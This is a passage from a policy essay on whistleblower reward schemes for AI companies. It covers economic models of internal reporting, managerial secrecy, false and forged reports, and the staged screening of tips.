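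2. The company learns how much it would gain and decides whether to break the law.
3. If it does, the employee learns what going to the regulator would cost them personally, and goes if the reward is larger. The company then pays a fine.

At the first stage, the employee's benefit from reporting internally is

D × (H − V)

D is how much an internal report lowers the chance that the company breaks the law. H is how much the violation would trouble the employee, in dollars. V is how much the employee could expect to make, after costs, by going to the regulator if the company broke the law. The employee reports internally if the benefit of doing so exceeds the personal cost.

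With no reward, nobody goes to the regulator, so the company fears no fine and ignores its compliance office. D is then zero, and an internal report is pointless. As the reward rises, the company starts to take internal warnings seriously, but V rises too, and an employee who persuades the company to stop loses the chance of a reward. Once V exceeds H, the employee does better by letting the violation happen, and internal reporting falls to zero.

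Iwasaki gives a numerical example without a currency. If each unit is worth $100,000, the violation does $12 million of harm. The employee feels a tenth of that as a personal loss, so H is $1.2 million. The company expects a $5 million fine if the employee goes to the regulator. Its gain from the violation could be up to $10 million, or up to $5 million after an internal report. Reporting internally costs the employee up to $1.5 million, and reporting externally costs up to $1.3 million. Iwasaki's formulas give these results, where the reward is an average that allows for the chance of getting nothing.

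| Average reward | Employee reports internally | Company breaks the law | If it does, employee goes to the regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| $500,000 | 14% | 78% | 38% |
| $1 million | 21% | 53% | 77% |
| $1.3 million | 18% | 41% | 100% |
| $1.6 million | 8% | 46% | 100% |
| $1.85 million | 0% | 50% | 100% |

Internal reporting peaks when the reward is about $1 million, but the best reward for society is $1.3 million, because the extra external reports deter more violations than the lost internal reports would have prevented. Above $1.3 million, every employee already reports to the regulator, so a larger reward only discourages internal reports.

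Severity-based payments can be large enough to stop internal reporting. In the earlier comparison, the top tier was worth $2 million for the hidden test and the share of the fine was worth $6 million for the chip exports, both past the point where internal reporting stops. The fixed payment was worth at most $125,000 on average, which is in the range where a larger reward encourages internal reporting. These figures somewhat overstate the problem, because people would probably care more about graver violations, which would raise H. If H were $2.4 million, internal reporting would stop at a reward worth $3.05 million.

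### What produces the turn

The fall in internal reporting depends on timing. Iwasaki assumes that the employee can warn the compliance office at once but can gather enough proof for a regulator only after the violation. An employee who could do both on the same day wouldn't have to choose between warning the company early and waiting for a reward. The result also requires that the employee cares about the harm and loses the reward if the company stops in time.

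A hidden safety test fits these assumptions well while the company is still preparing to release the model. Once the company releases the weights for anyone to download, an internal report can't undo the harm, so there is less reason to make one.

Iwasaki's assumption that the compliance office is honest and can't be corrupted fits worst. If the chief executive ordered the second, easier test, a compliance officer who reports to the chief executive may be unable to do much, and D is then close to zero at any reward. Iwasaki also assumes at first that regulators never find violations on their own. If they sometimes do, some employees report internally even without a reward, but the same rise and fall follows as long as regulators rarely find violations.

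### Do employees skip the compliance office?

Most people who report to an authority seem to try their employer first, even when a reward is available. Iwasaki collects three figures from American programmes. In a study of drug-company cases under the False Claims Act, 18 of 22 employees had reported internally first. Of 107 employees who sued under the Act between 2007 and 2010, 96 had done the same. Among SEC award recipients who had worked for the company they reported, about 83 per cent had raised the matter internally or knew that supervisors or compliance staff were aware of it. In Beri and Baker's sample, where few people could have earned a reward, only 15 of 30 went to someone inside the organisation first.

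In one of the drug-company cases, a Pfizer employee complained internally that the company was marketing a painkiller, Bextra, for uses that the US drug regulator had declined to approve. Pfizer carried on, the employee sued, and the company settled for $2.3 billion, of which the employee received about $51.5 million.

These figures show that some people still report internally when a reward is available, but not how many more would have done so without one. They also leave out everyone whose internal report worked, since those people had no need to go further.

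Iwasaki later tested the question by asking American adults to imagine that they worked for a carmaker whose cars illegally emitted harmful gases, and that collecting enough evidence for an authority might take a month. Among people whom a separate test classed as caring about others' welfare, 61 per cent said they would always report internally, even if that meant losing the reward, compared with 45 per cent of more self-interested people. This suggests that a reward would leave a good deal of internal reporting intact. Leeb (2025), in *International Criticism of Whistleblower Rewards Shown to be Unsubstantiated*, goes too far in writing that the study statistically disproves the idea that rewards discourage internal reporting. Many participants would not commit to reporting internally at every reward, and it's easier to give up an imaginary $1 million than a real one.

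### Managers who stop sharing information

Employers can also respond to rewards by telling fewer employees about problems. Lin Nan and Ronghuo Zheng model this in *Whistleblowing and Internal Communication*, published in The Accounting Review and summarized in McCombs School of Business' *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire*. In the model, a manager discovers a defect and decides whether to tell an employee, who could either fix it or report it to a regulator. With a moderate reward, the manager tells the employee, who usually fixes the defect. With a very large reward, the employee would be more likely to report it, so the manager keeps quiet. The defect then remains, and the regulator receives fewer reports because the employee doesn't know about it.

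In a simplified example with invented numbers, a manager at an AI company is deciding whether to tell an engineer about a faulty safeguard. The company gains $5 million if the engineer fixes it and loses $20 million if the engineer reports it to the regulator instead. Telling the engineer benefits the company on average only if the chance of a report is below 20 per cent. At 10 per cent, the company gains an average of $2.5 million, and at 30 per cent it loses the same amount. A reward that raised the engineer's chance of reporting from 10 to 30 per cent would therefore stop the manager from telling the engineer, reducing the number of reports to zero.

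Zheng gives the example of Theranos, a blood-testing company whose founder, Elizabeth Holmes, tightly controlled information about its faulty devices, so employees struggled to tell how serious the problems were. Theranos shows that secrecy can hide a dangerous product for a long time, but Holmes had many reasons for secrecy besides whistleblower rewards. The model is theoretical, and nobody seems to have measured how much information managers withhold because of rewards.

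Rewards could also lead managers to change what the company finds out. Nan's *Whistleblowing and Information System Design* models a manager who chooses how accurate the firm's early-warning system will be. Without whistleblowers, the manager wants it to be perfectly accurate. If the whistleblower reward is large enough and the manager has strong grounds to expect a defect, the manager prefers a system biased towards good news. An AI company that suspected its model could help make a pathogen might likewise choose a test that the model was likely to pass. The manager in Nan's model aims to maximise the firm's value, so this could happen even at a company that isn't trying to commit fraud.

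Still, rewards may be worthwhile even if they lead to some secrecy. *Leaks, disclosures and internal communication* (Banerjee, Hu and Kim, 2024) finds that stronger incentives reduce misconduct but also lead managers to manipulate what they tell employees, which can make the firm less valuable. For AI, a regulator would have to weigh the misconduct that rewards deter against the dangers that go unfixed because the right engineer never hears about them.

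### Employers who avoid hiring likely whistleblowers

A company can also try to avoid hiring potential whistleblowers. In De Mot and Mungan's model, a company that intends to break the law hires a worker only if the worker adds more to profits than the fine the company expects to pay because of them. If the fine is $8 million and the worker has a 25 per cent chance of reporting, the worker has to add more than $2 million. A larger reward raises this threshold because it makes the worker more likely to report.

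De Mot and Mungan support this by noting that former whistleblowers have trouble finding new jobs, presumably because employers expect them to report again. But their model has only one possible worker, so a company that doesn't hire that worker has no witness. An AI company with hundreds of engineers would still have many witnesses after rejecting one applicant. The effect seems more likely when managers choose a small team. For example, they might keep an engineer who has publicly criticised the company away from dangerous-capability tests, even if they are happy to employ that engineer elsewhere.

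### Small teams and automated research

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how countries could check that others were following an agreement on AI. One of its six methods is whistleblower programmes, which rely on the difficulty of keeping a large group quiet. Large AI projects involve many people. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta listed 529 for Llama 3 and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini. However, Baker and colleagues warn that a violator could confine the secret to a few loyal, closely watched people, and are unsure whether rewards would overcome a determined effort to do so.

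They have governments in mind, which can watch their citizens far more closely than a company can watch its staff. But an AI company needs only a few people to run a test and decide what to publish, so a manager can limit who knows about it. Suppose that everyone who knows about a hidden test has a 10 per cent chance of reporting it, independently of the others. If 40 people know, the chance of at least one report is 99 per cent. If the manager tells only four, it drops to 34 per cent. Even if a larger reward doubled each person's chance of reporting, the chance of at least one report would rise only to 59 per cent.

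AI companies have good reasons to limit who sees dangerous test results, so a regulator couldn't treat restricted access as a sign of guilt. It could require companies to send those results to a minimum group of people, including someone outside the team that built the model. Baker and colleagues also suggest letting employees privately check what their employer has told the inspectors. An engineer who ran the first, alarming test might not know that managers had dropped it, but would see from the company's filing that it was missing.

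Automation could shrink the group further. As AI systems take over more of the research, employees may lose the detailed view of the work they need to spot misconduct, according to *AIs as Whistleblowers*. If an AI agent runs the tests and writes the summary, the only people who know about an omission may be those who ordered it. Baker and colleagues expect some people to remain, such as leaders, staff who oversee how the company uses its models, and workers who build and maintain data centres. A reward programme that covered only research staff would exclude many of them.

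*AIs as Whistleblowers* proposes training the AI systems inside a company to report misconduct. These systems could replace some of the lost witnesses, but the article acknowledges that they might overwhelm reviewers with false alarms and that the company could sabotage the reporting channel. If an AI system's warning went only to managers who suppressed it, an employee who saw the warning could still take it to the regulator, and a reward programme should treat the warning as the employee's own information.

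### Credit for reporting internally first

A regulator can limit these side effects somewhat through its rules on who can claim a reward and when. It could refuse to pay anyone who hadn't first reported internally. The company would then get a chance to fix the problem, and the regulator would receive fewer tips about misunderstandings that a conversation could have cleared up. But reporting internally would also warn the people responsible, who could delete messages or remove the employee's access to the evidence. This risk would be greatest where senior managers were at fault.

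It might also expose employees to more retaliation. Leeb cites a National Whistleblower Center finding that 92 per cent of retaliation cases arise from internal reports. But if about 90 per cent of whistleblowers report internally first, most retaliation would follow internal reports even if they were no riskier than external ones.

The SEC encourages internal reporting without requiring it. It counts an internal report in favour of a larger award. If the employee also contacts the SEC within 120 days, it treats the tip as if it had arrived on the date of the internal report, so a colleague who goes straight to the SEC in the meantime doesn't get priority. The employee also gets credit for whatever the company's investigation finds and passes on to the SEC. These rules place little burden on the regulator, and an AI scheme could copy them with few changes.

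They don't solve the problem in Iwasaki's model, though, because a successful internal report leaves no fine to share. A regulator could pay a smaller sum to an employee whose internal report stopped a violation. In the example above, nobody reported internally when the average external reward was $1.85 million. Adding $300,000 for a successful internal report would restore internal reporting to 20 per cent and reduce the chance of a violation from 50 to 40 per cent. As with external reports that stop a violation, the regulator would need documents showing that managers had planned to go ahead.

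### Waiting periods

With a waiting period, employees can claim a reward only if they give the company time, perhaps 60 or 120 days, to respond to an internal report. This sets a deadline for the company and helps employees who would rather see the problem fixed than go to a regulator.

A 120-day wait could be too long at an AI company. If the company plans to release a dangerous model in three weeks, an employee who waits will be reporting a danger that the public already faces. Any waiting period would need exceptions for urgent danger, signs that someone is destroying evidence, and cases where the people who would receive the internal report are involved in the misconduct. Employees would then need a lawyer to know whether they qualified for an exception, and some would probably say nothing. For most staff, a bonus for reporting internally seems better than a compulsory wait.

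### Compliance staff and auditors

The case for a waiting period is stronger for people whose job is to handle other employees' reports. The IIA's *Internal audit and whistleblowing* notes that internal auditors may receive reports, sort them or investigate them. If auditors could claim a reward immediately, they could take a colleague's complaint to the regulator for the money, and employees would soon stop confiding in them. Auditors might also have a reason to let a violation grow instead of fixing it.

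Barring compliance and audit staff from rewards altogether would exclude some of the best-informed people in the company, who are also the most likely to know that managers have ignored a warning. The SEC generally excludes them, but lets them claim a reward once the company's senior compliance, legal or audit figures, or their own supervisor, have known about the problem for 120 days. It waives the wait if the company is obstructing an investigation or if investors could suffer substantial financial harm. The bill on chip smuggling also has a 120-day rule. An AI scheme would need to add physical danger to the exceptions, since a model that helps someone make a pathogen might not cause investors any financial harm.

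It would also have to define compliance staff narrowly. They are fairly easy to distinguish from traders at a bank, but at an AI company, the engineers who test models for dangerous abilities also do a kind of compliance work. A broad exclusion would rule out the people who ran the hidden test. The wait should apply to staff who receive or investigate reports, not to those who discover dangers through their own testing. Whether the law protects someone from retaliation for a report made as part of their job is a separate matter.

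### People who took part

Paying someone who helped to break the law is hard to defend in public. It could also encourage people to join in a violation and report it later, and a defence lawyer would easily discredit such a witness. The Justice Department's new fraud programme, WHIP, excludes anyone who took an active part in the violation.

But at least a fifth of Beri and Baker's whistleblowers were complicit. That share could be higher for secrets that only a few people know, because everyone who knows may have done some of the work. A strict exclusion would also let managers silence their staff by involving them. A manager could get all four people who knew about the hidden test to sign off on the misleading document, and none of them could then claim a reward.

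Reducing the award, as the SEC does, avoids this. The regulator could exclude whoever planned or ordered the violation and pay a lower percentage to people who followed instructions, with a smaller reduction for those who objected at the time. The reduction can't be too large. If officials planned to halve the award, the engineer who needed $6.7 million would need a full award of $13.4 million. The engineer might also fear prosecution, which an award wouldn't prevent.

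### Unpaid outside testers

Some outside testers work for AI companies without pay, so a scheme limited to employees and contractors would leave them out. Because they have no salary or vested shares to lose, a fairly small reward could persuade them to report. They can also catch a company lying about what they found. If a tester found that a model gave useful instructions for making a pathogen and the company then wrote that outside testing had found no serious problems, the tester could prove that the statement was false.

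Testers usually can't tell whether managers misled the public on purpose or never saw the result. They may also want publicity for their findings. A reward for every alarming result would bring in many reports about faults that the company had already disclosed or was fixing. The effect that Nan and Zheng describe could be especially strong with testers, because a company can easily invite fewer of them but can't build a model without engineers.

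The regulator could make testers eligible only when they have evidence that the company broke a rule, for example by misstating the testers' results, and leave ordinary faults to bug bounties. The legislature could also require some outside testing before release. Otherwise, companies might respond to generous rewards by shutting testers out, leaving the public knowing less about AI models than it does now.

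## How false reports arise and what they cost

An outside tester who finds an alarming result and then reads a reassuring safety document may wrongly conclude that managers hid the result. A tester who reports this has made a false report by mistake, whereas a malicious reporter knows the allegation is untrue. Rewards probably bring in more false reports of both kinds, and officials often can't tell them apart when they arrive.

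### Why people make false reports

Employees of AI companies can easily make honest mistakes when reporting misconduct. Suppose an engineer's test in March shows that a model helps novices make a pathogen. In April, after the engineer has moved to another project, colleagues strengthen the safeguards, repeat the test and publish only the new result. The engineer could sincerely but wrongly report that the company was selling a model it knew to be dangerous. Beri and Baker also warn that AI violations may not be clear-cut. An employee may find it hard to judge whether a system is potentially high-risk before anyone has used it.

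Rewards give people a reason to exaggerate. Under the price list suggested earlier, proof of a late filing would earn $20,000 and proof of hidden evidence about a catastrophic danger would earn $3 million. Someone who could prove only the late filing would be tempted to allege the hidden danger. The exaggeration may not be deliberate. The legal scholar Amanda Rose, quoted in *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud*, thinks that the SEC is unlikely to receive many outright fabrications but that a large bounty could lead people "to view honest conduct as suspicious".

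Other people report to get back at an employer. An engineer who missed a promotion could falsely accuse the manager who decided against it of rewriting a test summary. But a grudge is weak evidence that a report is false. Ten of the 30 whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample seemed to have one, and all 30 reports succeeded. A grudge may also result from the misconduct itself, as when a company punishes an employee for an internal warning.

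A rival or a critic might file a false report just to trigger an investigation. Suppose a report forces an audit that costs an AI company $2 million and delays its next model by six weeks. If each week of delay is worth $5 million to a competitor, the competitor gains $30 million even if the auditors find nothing. A campaigner who thinks all advanced AI is too dangerous might also welcome the delay. Neither seems to have happened in any confirmed case. But AI staff move between competitors, so a rival could probably find someone who knows the company well enough to invent a convincing story. Cutting the reward would do little to prevent such reports, because the reward isn't the motive.

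### Why claims about AI are hard to settle

Officials can check an accusation of illegal chip exports against shipping records. Claims about how a model behaves are harder to check, partly because the same model can respond differently to the same request. Suppose a model gives dangerous instructions in 5 per cent of attempts. A tester who makes ten attempts has a 40 per cent chance of seeing this at least once. The company could then repeat the ten attempts and honestly find nothing. With 100 attempts, the chance of seeing the failure is over 99 per cent, so a regulator can settle such a dispute by testing more. But the regulator would need the same version of the model with the same safeguards, and the company may have changed both by then.

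Experts disagree about how much danger is too much, and more testing doesn't resolve that disagreement. Suppose novices complete 30 per cent of the steps in a laboratory task using an AI model, and 22 per cent using an ordinary search engine. If no law or company policy sets a threshold, a report that the model is unsafe is neither clearly true nor clearly false.

Documents can settle some disputes, but they are now easy to forge. In January 2026, a Reddit user claimed to be a developer at a food delivery company and said it used a "desperation score" to manipulate drivers' pay. The post received over 87,000 upvotes and tens of millions of views, according to PR Daily's *A Reddit hoax went viral then DoorDash and Uber Eats fired back*. The poster supported the claim with an 18-page "internal" document and what looked like an Uber Eats employee badge. Journalist Casey Newton found that the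 evidence was AI-generated, as he describes in Platformer's *Debunking the AI food delivery hoax that fooled Reddit*. According to Semafor's *AI-generated Reddit post shows challenges in detecting fact from fiction*, AI detectors and contact with Uber exposed the hoax, but documents are likely to become much harder to verify.

The poster had no official reward to gain, so a regulator offering $3 million for similar documents should expect some forgeries. It could catch many of them by demanding the company's own records, which a journalist can't do. Easy forgery also helps guilty companies, because they can dismiss a genuine leaked message as fake.

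### How false reports weaken deterrence

Innocent companies bear the most obvious cost of false reports. But false reports that succeed also give companies less reason to obey the law. Givati (2018), in *Of Snitches and Riches*, explains why. A company that thinks only about money compares its gain from a violation with the extra punishment it can expect. If it might face punishment even when innocent, obeying the law removes only part of the risk. It therefore complies when

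gain ≤ sanction × (chance of punishment if guilty − chance if innocent)

The table applies this to a sanction of $100 million.

| Chance of punishment if guilty | Chance if innocent | Largest gain deterred |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | $9 million |
| 30% | 5% | $25 million |
| 30% | 25% | $5 million |

If a reward programme raised a guilty company's chance of punishment from 10 to 30 per cent and an innocent company's from 1 to 5 per cent, the law would deter misconduct that offered much larger gains. If the innocent company's chance rose to 25 per cent instead, deterrence would be weaker than before the programme, even though a guilty company's risk would still have tripled. A company that faces a 25 per cent chance of punishment even if it does nothing wrong has little reason to turn down a $6 million gain from misconduct.

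Beri and Baker similarly conclude that compliance depends on how likely false reports are to succeed, and little on how many there are. That is right if officials have time to examine every report, but otherwise the number matters too. Suppose an AI regulator has enough specialists to examine 60 claims a year, and 20 of those they examine are false. If this cuts the chance of punishing a guilty company from 30 to 20 per cent, and the chance for an innocent one stays at 5 per cent, the largest gain from misconduct that the penalty would deter falls from $25 million to $15 million. That would happen even if all 20 false reports failed.

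Forced audits have a similar effect. Suppose an audit costs a company $10 million, including delays, and officials audit 40 per cent of guilty companies and 20 per cent of innocent ones. Audits then cost guilty companies $4 million on average and innocent ones $2 million, so the risk of an audit adds $2 million to the largest gain from misconduct that can be deterred. If rivals can trigger audits so easily that officials audit 40 per cent of innocent companies too, the risk of an audit adds no deterrence, and each innocent company loses $4 million on average.

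### When a larger reward stops helping

A larger reward attracts more true reports and more false ones, so it raises the chance of punishment for both guilty and innocent companies. In Givati's model, a guilty company's chance of punishment is the chance that an employee reports it multiplied by the chance that a true report succeeds. For an innocent company, it is the chance that an employee makes a false report multiplied by the chance that a false report succeeds. The model solves for the smallest reward that would deter the company from misconduct.

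In a simple version with invented numbers, the company's gain is $20 million and the sanction is $100 million, so the two chances have to differ by 20 percentage points. Employees' personal costs are spread evenly between zero and $2 million, and employees report whenever the expected reward exceeds the cost. True reports succeed half the time. If false reports succeed with chance x, the smallest reward that deters the company is

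$400,000 / (0.5² − x²)

The formula contains squares because the chance of success affects both whether employees report and whether the report then leads to punishment. The last column of the table assumes that each wrongful punishment costs society $50 million, for example by delaying a useful product.

| Chance that a false report succeeds | Smallest deterring reward | Chance of punishing an innocent company | Average cost to society |
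|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $1.6 million | 0.2% | $0.1 million |
| 20% | $1.9 million | 3.8% | $1.9 million |
| 30% | $2.5 million | 11% | $5.6 million |
| 40% | No reward is enough | – | – |

The reward should rise as false reports become more likely to succeed, because a larger reward increases true reports by more than false ones, as long as true reports are more likely to succeed. The larger reward widens the gap between the two chances again, but it also leads to more punishment of innocent companies. Givati therefore adds a second test, under which a reward is worth offering only if the average cost of wrongful punishment is less than the net harm the reward prevents. If the violation does $5 million of net harm, the best reward rises at first and then drops to zero once false reports succeed about 29 per cent of the time.

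Givati's earlier paper, *A theory of whistleblower rewards* (2016), finds that the best reward also rises and then falls as the whistleblower's personal cost increases. In the example, if 5 per cent of false reports succeed, raising the highest personal cost from $2 million to $4 million would raise the reward needed from $1.6 million to $3.2 million. But Givati concludes that when the personal cost is very high, it is better to offer no reward and tolerate the violations than to bear the social cost of whistleblowing.

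Beri and Baker cite the 2016 paper as finding that the best reward rises with personal cost, but they leave out that it drops to zero once that cost is high enough. Their summary does match the main part of the 2018 article, which covers only how much an existing programme should pay. The omission matters because Beri and Baker argue that AI whistleblowers should get a higher percentage, partly because they have so much to lose. In Givati's model, losses that large might instead mean that no reward is worthwhile. It is unclear where that point lies for AI, but protecting whistleblowers from retaliation would lower their personal cost and so make it less likely that AI has passed it.

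Givati's reward depends on how large the violator's gain is compared with the sanction. The US penalty for underpaying tax is 75 per cent of the missing tax for fraud but 20 per cent for negligence. Negligence is therefore harder to deter per dollar of unpaid tax, and Givati concludes that, other things being equal, reports of negligence need a larger reward than reports of fraud.

Rewards have limits under California's SB 53, which caps fines at $1 million per violation. A company that would gain $5 million from a false safety statement has a reason to make it even if it is certain to be fined. No reward can remove that incentive, so Beri and Baker are right to recommend sanctions large enough to outweigh the gain.

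Givati suggests that ordinary investigators may be a better option than rewards if false reports succeed too often. Investigators must be paid even if they find nothing, but they don't depend on tips from people who want a reward. An AI regulator could use its own inspectors to look for vaguely defined dangers and pay rewards for reports of violations that records can prove. Givati expects reports to be easier to fabricate when they rest on someone's word instead of hard evidence, though the Reddit hoax suggests that a document alone may no longer be hard evidence.

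### Setting rewards, penalties and proof together

One weakness of Givati's model is that liars risk no legal penalty. Paolo Buccirossi, Giovanni Immordino and Giancarlo Spagnolo add such a penalty in *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud*. In their model, a company decides whether to break the law, and an employee who knows what it did decides whether to report the company. The employee gets the reward if a court rules against the company and pays a penalty if the court clears it. The court sometimes convicts an innocent company or clears a guilty one, and the company may retaliate whatever the verdict.

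A report is worth making if

chance of success × reward > chance of failure × penalty + loss from retaliation

The scheme works when this condition holds for honest reports but not for false ones. The table shows which penalties would achieve that if retaliation costs the employee $668,400, the engineer's expected loss in the earlier examples, and courts rule against 60 per cent of guilty companies.

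| Reward | If courts punish 5% of innocent companies | If courts punish 25% of innocent companies |
|---|---|---|
| $250,000 | None | None |
| $3 million | $0 to $2.8 million | $110,000 to $2.8 million |
| $20 million | $350,000 to $28 million | $5.8 million to $28 million |

The $250,000 reward is too small to make even a true report worthwhile. With the $3 million reward, fear of retaliation also deters most liars, so the penalty for false reports can be small or even zero. The $20 million reward, which is 20 per cent of a $100 million fine, needs a much larger penalty. If courts make many mistakes, the minimum penalty is $5.8 million, which few employees could pay. Buccirossi and colleagues therefore call for criminal penalties where rewards are large.

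Retaliation deters only people it can still harm, and someone who has left the industry for good might lose nothing by reporting. Deterring that person from lying for a $3 million reward would require a penalty of at least $158,000, even if courts punished only 5 per cent of falsely accused companies.

In this version of the model, honest employees also pay the penalty when a court wrongly clears the company. A more realistic version greatly reduces that risk by adding a second trial, in which a court punishes the employee only if it concludes that the employee lied. Both versions assume that every report leads to a trial, but real agencies drop most tips. If employees had to pay a penalty every time officials were too busy to act, few honest people would report.

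Legislators also have to choose the standard of proof, meaning how sure a court must be before it rules against the company. If the standard is too strict, true reports fail so often that nobody makes them, and the company can break the law safely. If it is too lax, employees report the company whether or not it is guilty, so obeying the law protects it less. The only change that always helps is making courts more accurate, so that they rule against fewer innocent companies and clear fewer guilty ones.

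In the model, an employee can also threaten an innocent company with a false report and ask for money to keep quiet. Counts of false reports would not include these threats. If the fine is $100 million and courts punish 5 per cent of innocent companies, the company would pay up to $5 million to avoid the risk. With a 20 per cent share of the fine, the false report would be worth only $1 million to the employee, before any penalty or retaliation, so both would prefer a deal. A fixed payment wouldn't remove the danger, because the amount the company would pay depends on the fine.

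Buccirossi and colleagues advise against rewards where courts are imprecise and protection from retaliation is weak, or where penalties for false reports are mild. They suggest that mild penalties may help explain why Europeans oppose rewards. Even good courts could be imprecise about AI if their country has no agreed threshold for danger and few officials who can repeat a test. On this reasoning, a legislature should first reward reports of violations that records can prove, such as a missing filing or an illegal chip shipment. It could add rewards for claims about dangerous models once officials can judge those claims reliably.

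### How common are false reports?

The SEC received about 27,000 tips in fiscal 2025, but two people sent roughly 12,000 of them. The same two sent more than 14,000 the year before. *Is SEC Whistleblower Program Topping Out*, an article by the law firm Carlton Fields, puts their 2023 total at about 7,000 and doubts that their tips are useful. Without their tips, the fiscal 2024 rate rises from one award for every 530 tips, the figure given earlier, to one for about every 230. Both figures are rough because cases take years and most awards come from older tips.

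These two people show how easily a few reporters can inflate the totals, though they may believe everything they reported. At the average processing cost of $2,263 per tip mentioned earlier, 12,000 tips would cost $27 million a year, but repetitive complaints presumably cost much less to process. A small AI office might struggle more with someone who sent hundreds of different claims about model behaviour, each needing a technical test.

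The "frivolous" submissions discussed in the SEC's report for fiscal 2025 are applications for awards, not tips. After a case ends in a large enough sanction, people who believe they helped can apply for a share of the money. The SEC can permanently bar anyone who makes three or more applications that are frivolous or have no plausible link between the person's tip and the case. It barred five people that year, explaining that such applications use up resources and delay good ones.

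The SEC also refused awards to 275 people in fiscal 2025, nearly six for each of the 48 who received one. Its report gives several typical reasons, any of which could apply to an accurate tip: the person provided the information only after officials had asked for it, the information wasn't original, or enforcement staff never received it or didn't use it.

A count of malicious reports is much harder to find. Buccirossi and colleagues write that fraudulent reports haven't been a major problem for several US programmes, and their VoxEU article makes the same point, but neither gives a rate. Nyreröd and Spagnolo (2021), in *Myths and numbers on whistleblower rewards*, argue that much of the writing on rewards has no empirical backing or contradicts independent research. Spagnolo co-wrote all three works, so they aren't independent of one another. The False Claims Act study by Dey, Heese and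 Pérez-Cavazos gives some independent support, since larger rewards didn't seem to bring in mostly weak suits.

Malicious reports are probably rare in the American programmes, but nobody can measure the rate precisely. Officials who can't confirm a tip have little reason to spend more time investigating whether the reporter lied, and a successful lie appears in the records as a true report. The evidence also comes mainly from fraud cases, where investigators can often establish the facts from bank records and invoices, and most of it predates convincing AI forgeries. An AI regulator should therefore expect more false reports than these programmes seem to receive, particularly about how models behave.

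Regulators reject honest tips as well as malicious ones, so it would be a mistake to treat every rejected tip as malicious. Suppose a regulator receives 1,000 tips, of which 300 are true, 650 are honest mistakes and 50 are lies. It acts on 100 of the true tips and two of the lies, and rejects the other 898. Of those, 200 are true, 650 are honest mistakes and 48 are lies. If the regulator punished everyone whose tip it rejected, it would punish about 18 honest people for every liar.

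## Safeguards against false reports

A regulator can check tips in stages, running cheap checks first and expensive ones only on the tips that pass. Each stage removes some false reports but can also reject true ones.

### From sworn tip to payment

If an AI regulator copied the SEC's rules, an engineer who reported that a company hid a test in which its model helped novices make a pathogen would have to sign a declaration to qualify for an award. The engineer would declare, under penalty of perjury, that the information was true to the best of their "knowledge and belief" (Code of Federal Regulations, *Procedures for submitting original information*, 2024). The SEC (2010) proposed this requirement to deter false submissions. The phrase "knowledge and belief" protects people who are honestly wrong. The declaration should deter some people who would lie for money, but not a foreign rival whom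 prosecutors can't reach. The threat of perjury charges may also scare honest employees out of reporting.

Whistleblowers can submit a tip anonymously and still qualify for an SEC award, but only through a lawyer. The lawyer checks the client's identity and keeps a signed copy of the form. The client agrees in advance that the lawyer will hand over the form within seven days of a request if the SEC suspects a lie, so anonymity doesn't protect liars from prosecution. But an engineer who can't find a lawyer may never report. Beri and Baker suggest an anonymous online platform instead, which would be easier to use but could leave officials unable to identify a liar.

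Officials then do a first credibility check, asking whether the tip describes a breach of a rule, whether the sender could know about it, and whether details such as dates and model names are right. This removes spam, general complaints about AI and crude fabrications. It can also remove true tips from people who write badly or know only part of the story, such as a contractor who noticed that some results had disappeared but had never seen them. The regulator could recover some of these tips by searching rejected ones whenever a new tip arrives about the same company.

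Next, officials ask for evidence. Under the eCFR's *Eligibility and forms*, the SEC can require whistleblowers to explain their information and provide everything else they have on the subject. A forger would have to invent details, such as who attended a meeting or how staff scored a test, that officials could check against company records. This stage may lose true tips from employees who no longer have access to the evidence or are afraid to copy it. The regulator should therefore let whistleblowers say where the evidence is, such as by giving the number of a test run and the folder that holds it, and demand the records itself.

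Technical verification screens out honest mistakes about how a model behaves, but it can also screen out a true report if the company has changed the model since the reported behavior occurred.

The company then gets a chance to answer. This could clear up the kind of mistake described earlier, in which an engineer didn't know that colleagues had strengthened the safeguards and repeated the test. But if the company hears of the allegation before officials have secured the records, it may delete them, work out who made the report, or offer a false explanation that officials can't disprove.

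Officials then make a finding, and a stricter standard of proof stops more false reports but loses more true ones. For AI Act cases, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) could help recover some true reports, because it allows officials to reopen a closed case if they relied on misleading information. A business that builds on the model can also comment before officials close a case that began with its complaint. A legislature could give whistleblowers the same right, since they may be able to spot a false explanation.

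The SEC evaluates award claims only after any appeals are over, so that it doesn't pay for findings that a court later overturns. The wait may discourage honest people from reporting if they can't afford it.

### Why most surviving tips may still be false

Suppose 50 out of 1,000 tips are true, and the first check passes 90 per cent of true tips and 10 per cent of false ones. It passes 45 true tips and 95 false ones. Only about a third of the tips that officials investigate are therefore true, even though the check is right 90 per cent of the time, because false tips initially outnumber true ones 19 to 1.

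The table adds a second, independent check with the same accuracy, followed by a full investigation that confirms 80 per cent of the remaining true tips and 5 per cent of the false ones. The last column shows how much false reporters would receive if the regulator paid $100,000 for every confirmed tip. The fractions are averages.

| Stage | True tips left | False tips left | Share that are true | Paid for false tips |
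|---|---|---|---|---|
| Received | 50 | 950 | 5% | $95 million |
| First check | 45 | 95 | 32% | $9.5 million |
| Second check | 40.5 | 9.5 | 81% | $950,000 |
| Full investigation | 32.4 | 0.5 | 99% | $47,500 |

Paying rewards only after a proven result keeps nearly all the money from false reporters, but by then the regulator has also lost about 18 of the 50 true tips.

The second check helps this much only if it can catch what the first one misses. If half of the 95 surviving false tips rest on forgeries that both checks miss, about 52 false tips survive the second check instead of 9.5, and only 44 per cent of the tips that officials investigate are sound. Finding the original memo on the company's servers or repeating the test adds much more than the little gained by asking a second official to read the same memo.

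A second check can also save money. If it costs $5,000 per tip and a full investigation costs $50,000, it reduces the total cost from $7 million to $3.2 million. It also loses 4.5 more true tips, so the regulator saves about $840,000 for each one. That could be worthwhile for tips about late filings, but far too risky for tips about models that could help someone make a pathogen. For the most serious allegations, the regulator could investigate any tip that passes either check, which would keep 99 per cent of the true tips and 19 per cent of the false ones.

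### Repeat filers and deposits

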